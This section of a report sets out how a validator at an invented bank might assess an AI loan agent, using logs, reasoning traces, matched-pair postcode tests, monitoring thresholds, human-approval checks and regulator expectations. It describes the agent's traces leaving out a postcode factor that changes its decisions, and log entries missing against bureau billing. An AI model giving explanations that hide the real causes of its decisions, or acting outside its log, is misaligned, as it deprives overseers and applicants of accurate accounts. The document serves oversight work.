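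The validator can find out which of these sources is worth the bank's money by tracking how often each one's suggestions prove right. For each suggestion, the validator records the source and the prediction, then runs the agent on new files that fit the suggested condition and on similar files that don't. Suppose the search and the traces each supply 15 suggestions, and six from the search prove right but only one from the traces does. The bank would then know where to look next, and it would have seven failure conditions to describe to its loan officers.

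## Reaching and recording a validation decision

By now the hypothetical bank's validator has a checked log, disclosure rates for the traces, results from matched pairs and a few confirmed failure conditions. Combining these into one soundness score would be a mistake, because they bear on different claims. The table shows how each kind of evidence can support the four claims from the start of the review.

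| Claim | Action log | Reasoning trace | Counterfactual perturbation | Interpretability finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on a file | Settles, once outside records confirm that nothing is missing | Supports: it can point to a misread figure, which the validator then checks | Does not reach: a test is a new run | Does not reach: it concerns the network, not the tools or the bank's systems |
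| Why it happened | Does not reach: the same log fits several reasons | Supports: it offers reasons to test | Settles whether changing a fact changes the answer, but not how | Supports: it can identify part of the mechanism on the files studied |
| What will happen on new files | Supports, for files like those already logged | Supports, weakly: traces help readers predict answers a little | Supports: it can confirm a failure condition on fresh files | Supports, weakly: internal signs may flag doubtful files |
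| What will not happen | Supports an upper limit on how often it happens | Does not reach: a model can leave out a cause | Supports a limit on the effect of the factor tested | Does not reach: the method may miss the relevant feature |

Nothing in the table can establish that something will not happen. The validator can establish this only where the bank's own software prevents it, as when the bank never gives the agent a tool for sending money. The bank should therefore enforce as many of its important prohibitions as it can in ordinary code.

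Outcomes analysis is missing from the table because the invented bank has no repayment data yet. Once the bank has that data, it will be the best support for predictions about similar files, at least for the loans the bank approved.

### When sources agree or disagree

Suppose the bakery's trace and the agent's closing summary both give low reserves as the reason for the decline. Their agreement is little evidence that this was the real reason, because the same model wrote both and could draw on the trace when it wrote the summary.

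A small calculation shows how much double counting can inflate a validator's confidence. The validator starts with even odds that low reserves caused the decline. Earlier tests (also invented) suggest that traces cite reserves in 80% of declines caused by low reserves and 40% of other declines. Finding reserves in the trace therefore doubles the odds to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the summary always repeats the trace's reason, reading it should leave the probability at 67%. A validator who treated the summary as independent evidence would double the odds again to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

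The validator can judge whether two sources are independent by asking whether a single fault could have produced both. By this test, the agent's log and the credit bureau's bill are independent, but the log and a program that only reads the log are not. A language model that judges traces may miss the same errors as the agent if both come from the same provider. An underwriter who reads the agent's recommendation before forming a view is also less independent, because that view partly repeats the recommendation.

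A trace and a perturbation test can conflict in two ways, which the validator should handle differently. In the first, the trace lists low reserves as the reason, but the agent still recommends declining the loan after the validator raises the reserves in the file. The trace may still be accurate, because the file may contain a second sufficient reason, such as an unpaid tax bill. The validator should call the trace incomplete only if the agent still recommends declining after the validator also removes the other obstacles.

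In the other case, the trace doesn't mention the postcode, but changing the postcode changes the recommendation. This mismatch has fewer innocent explanations. Once the validator has ruled out random variation, a contradictory file and a model update between runs, they should accept the test result over the trace, because models often leave causes out of their traces. The validator should then stop using traces to check for the influence of postcodes, though traces may still be useful for other checks.

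### Keeping the rationale out of the calculation

A well-written rationale can sway a person who has to quantify the risk. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a design that keeps the rationale out of the calculation and uses it only for validation and review. A language model reads the evidence and returns a probability for each of several situations that people defined in advance, along with a written rationale. A formula then combines the probabilities with the system's prior estimates.

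For each situation, the formula is

new probability ∝ expected probability × (model's probability)^η

and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model's view counts. Suppose the invented bank expects 10% of borrowers like the bakery to be in financial distress, and the model puts the probability at 80% after reading the file. With η = 1 the combined figure is 31%, with η = 0.5 it is 18%, and with η = 0 the bank ignores the model and stays at 10%. The bank could send every file above a chosen figure to a senior underwriter.

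Dixon tested the design on financial markets, not lending. The model classified the market into one of four conditions, from "risk-on" to "crisis", using daily share prices from 2021 to 2025. Dixon's risk measure is the product of the uncertainty of the system's beliefs, a factor that grows when those beliefs shift suddenly, and the size of recent bad losses. It was highest between March and June 2025, a period that included a shock over American tariffs and fighting between Israel and Iran.

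That is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence for the design. Dixon doesn't compare the results with those of the same formula without a language model. The method also calls for a calibration score, which would show whether events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, but Dixon doesn't report one. The model might also have recognised the events if it was trained after they happened.

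Separating rationale from calculation remains a good idea for a loan agent, with two cautions. If the model writes its rationale before its probabilities, the text can still affect the numbers, so the bank should test both orders. The probabilities also come from the same network as the text, so if the postcode affects the agent's recommendations, it may affect its probabilities too.

### Compensating for an unknown mechanism

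A bank that doesn't know how its agent reaches an answer can still limit the damage from a wrong one. Where the consequences are serious, the OCC (2026) suggests less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

Narrowing the permitted use is the simplest measure because the validator then has fewer claims to support. For example, if the agent only extracts figures from tax returns, the validator doesn't have to show why it would recommend declining a bakery's loan application.

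An input-range check is a short program that runs before the agent. It compares each file with the range the bank has tested, such as loans under $100,000, certain counties and industries, and at least twelve months of bank statements. Files outside that range go to an underwriter. The check would catch files from the fishing town, but not a file that is unusual in a way nobody thought to list.

The bank can also limit the agent to actions that are easy to reverse. The agent can add recommendations to a queue, where the bank can easily withdraw them, but it shouldn't send letters. If it sent a letter declining the bakery's loan, the owner might go to another lender before the bank could reverse the decision.

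Human approval is the measure banks reach for most readily, and its value depends on how often the person catches a mistake. Dixon gives a simple estimate:

effectiveness = 1 − (incidents after the control ÷ incidents before)

If human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness is 0.8, and 20% of the original risk remains. The estimate works only for incidents that somebody notices. The bank might not notice when it wrongly declines a business, so it could record zero such incidents both before and after introducing human approval.

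The hypothetical bank could directly measure how often its officers catch errors by planting 50 wrong recommendations in their queues and stopping those files before any letter goes out. If the officers catch 20, the estimated catch rate for errors of that kind is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. Officers who spend eight seconds on a file may catch fewer. The bank could require each officer to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

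Dixon also suggests combining categories of risk, such as privacy and compliance, by weighting each according to past losses. For this bank, this weighting would give wrongly declined applicants almost no weight, because nobody records what the bank loses by turning them away.

Monitoring needs a threshold set in advance. Suppose underwriters review 100 random files a month without seeing the agent's recommendations. At the trial's disagreement rate of 6%, they would disagree with the agent on about six. An alarm set at 12 disagreements would go off by chance in about one month in 60. But if the true rate doubled to 12%, the alarm would go off in only slightly more than half of months, so the bank should also look at running totals. In a survey of mortgage lenders reported by National Mortgage Professional, 80% of the larger lenders had ongoing AI monitoring, but only 40% of the smaller ones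 did.

Unlike all these measures, using a simpler model for the decisive step makes the decision itself easier to understand. This is the argument for using the language model to extract the figures and a readable scorecard to make the recommendation.

### Three versions of the decision

On the invented evidence so far, the validator should approve the agent for drafting only:

> The agent may extract figures from loan files and draft a summary for the underwriter, but it may not recommend a decision. In tests on 400 files, changing only the postcode raised declines from 40 to 100, and the bank has no repayment data. The underwriter checks every figure against its source.

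Drafting a summary is safer than recommending a decision, but a summary that dwells on the weak points of businesses in poorer areas could still lead an underwriter to decline them. To check for this, the validator should give the drafts for each version of some matched files to different underwriters and compare their decisions.

The next version allows recommendations:

> The agent may recommend approving, declining or referring loans of up to $100,000 in the listed industries and counties. Files with less than twelve months of statements go straight to an underwriter. A loan officer records their own view before seeing the recommendation and makes the final decision. The agent's approval lapses after six months or when the provider changes the model.

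The decision in this case could change if the postcode effect disappeared. The developers could remove the address from the files, and the validator could repeat the comparison on both matched pairs and real businesses from the two areas. If ten of 400 pairs switched in each direction, the measured difference would be zero, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points either way. With 1,000 applications a year from poorer areas, that margin could mean up to 22 extra declines, and the bank would have to decide whether it could accept that. The validator would also want evidence that officers catch most planted errors.

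A better disclosure rate shouldn't affect the case for validating the agent, because an agent that openly marks a bakery down for its postcode is still penalising it for its location. If interpretability work finds that a neighbourhood feature drives the recommendations, that would count against the agent, but failing to find one shouldn't count in its favour.

The validator should refuse approval if the records themselves prove unreliable:

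> The bank may not use the agent on live applications, including for drafts. The credit bureau billed the bank for queries missing from the agent's log, and the developers cannot account for them. The developers may resubmit the agent when its log matches the bureau's billing records for a full month.

A refusal on these grounds is justified even for an agent that only writes drafts, because every other test relies on the log and the validator can't tell what those tests measured until the developers have found the gap. The draft comparison could also lead to a refusal if underwriters declined more businesses after reading the drafts with poorer postcodes. If the developers fixed both problems, the case would return to drafting only.

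### Wording the limits

A report can undo careful testing with one loose sentence, such as "the agent's reasoning shows that it declined the loan because of low reserves". The text shows only what the model wrote. The validator can describe it accurately and still make use of it:

| Evidence | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| A reasoning trace | "Before recommending decline, the model wrote that reserves covered three weeks and the policy required eight. Both figures match the documents. This review does not treat the text as proof of what caused the recommendation." |
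| A matched-pair test | "Replacing the postcode with one from a poorer area raised declines from 40 to 100 of 400 files. The validator does not know how the postcode has this effect." |
| Something missing from the traces | "Only 15 of those 100 traces cited the postcode as a reason. If a trace does not mention the postcode, the postcode may still have mattered." |
| A clean test record | "The validator found no mix-ups between applicants' accounts in 3,000 runs. On similar files, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000." |

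The wording on the loan officer's screen needs the same care. If the screen displays the trace under the heading "Reason for decision", most officers will read it as the reason, whatever the validation report says. "Model's working notes" would be a better label. When the bank tells the bakery's owner why it declined the loan, it should give the reason the officer checked and relied on, not a sentence copied from the trace.

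### What examiners may ask to see

In the United States, the examiner who reads all this will often work for a state, since state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI Supervisory Framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape reports that the framework sets out the questions, documents and risk tiers examiners may use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that it also covers generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out.

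Examiners may start with basic questions. Even if a bank reports that it uses no AI, they could ask for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). A vendor may have added AI in a routine update, or staff may be using tools the bank hasn't approved.

The invented bank should therefore be able to produce an inventory entry for the agent that names the provider, the model version and the permitted use. The entry should come with the validator's decision, the test files and results behind that decision, and a dated list of every change to the model, instructions and tools. An examiner could then trace any sentence in the decision to the runs that support it.

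If the bank has a national charter, its examiners will use the OCC's framework instead. The framework isn't legally binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). The OCC doesn't require a separate risk appetite for AI, so the bank can record the agent's failures under the credit, compliance and operational risks it already tracks.

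### When to review again

The vendor Certavixx Technologies responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Certavixx complains that the proposed practices describe controls but not how a board or supervisor could verify that they worked. For the most important systems, it wants a structured safety case before launch and a new validation whenever predefined changes occur. A vendor may have a commercial interest in more validation, but defining the changes in advance is sensible because otherwise the bank will have to decide whether a change matters when a new review is least convenient.

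The most important trigger is the provider changing the model. The validator's checks on the bank's own software, such as which tools the agent can call, remain valid, but the trial score, disclosure rates, matched-pair results and interpretability findings describe the old model. The agent should go back to only drafting until the validator has rerun the postcode pairs, the planted hints and the files for each known failure condition. If the new model does well on all of them, the validator can restore the old permissions. The validator should then search for new failure conditions, since the new model may have some.

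Some changes will come without notice. To catch them, the bank can run the same 50 borderline files every week and compare the recommendations with their usual pattern. It should also ask for a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees a warning before it changes.

The bank's own changes also count, because a new tool, a rewritten instruction, a lower reasoning setting, a revised lending policy or a branch in a new town can each alter the recommendations. An alarm from the monthly sample should start a review, and so should any failure that the validator's list of conditions doesn't cover.

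Events outside the bank can also make an assessment out of date. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator said the launch of powerful new AI models can require banks to update their cybersecurity risk assessments. For the loan agent, the equivalent might be a new model that applicants start using to write their business plans. The mix of files could then change too gradually to set off any single trigger, so the approval should also have an expiry date.
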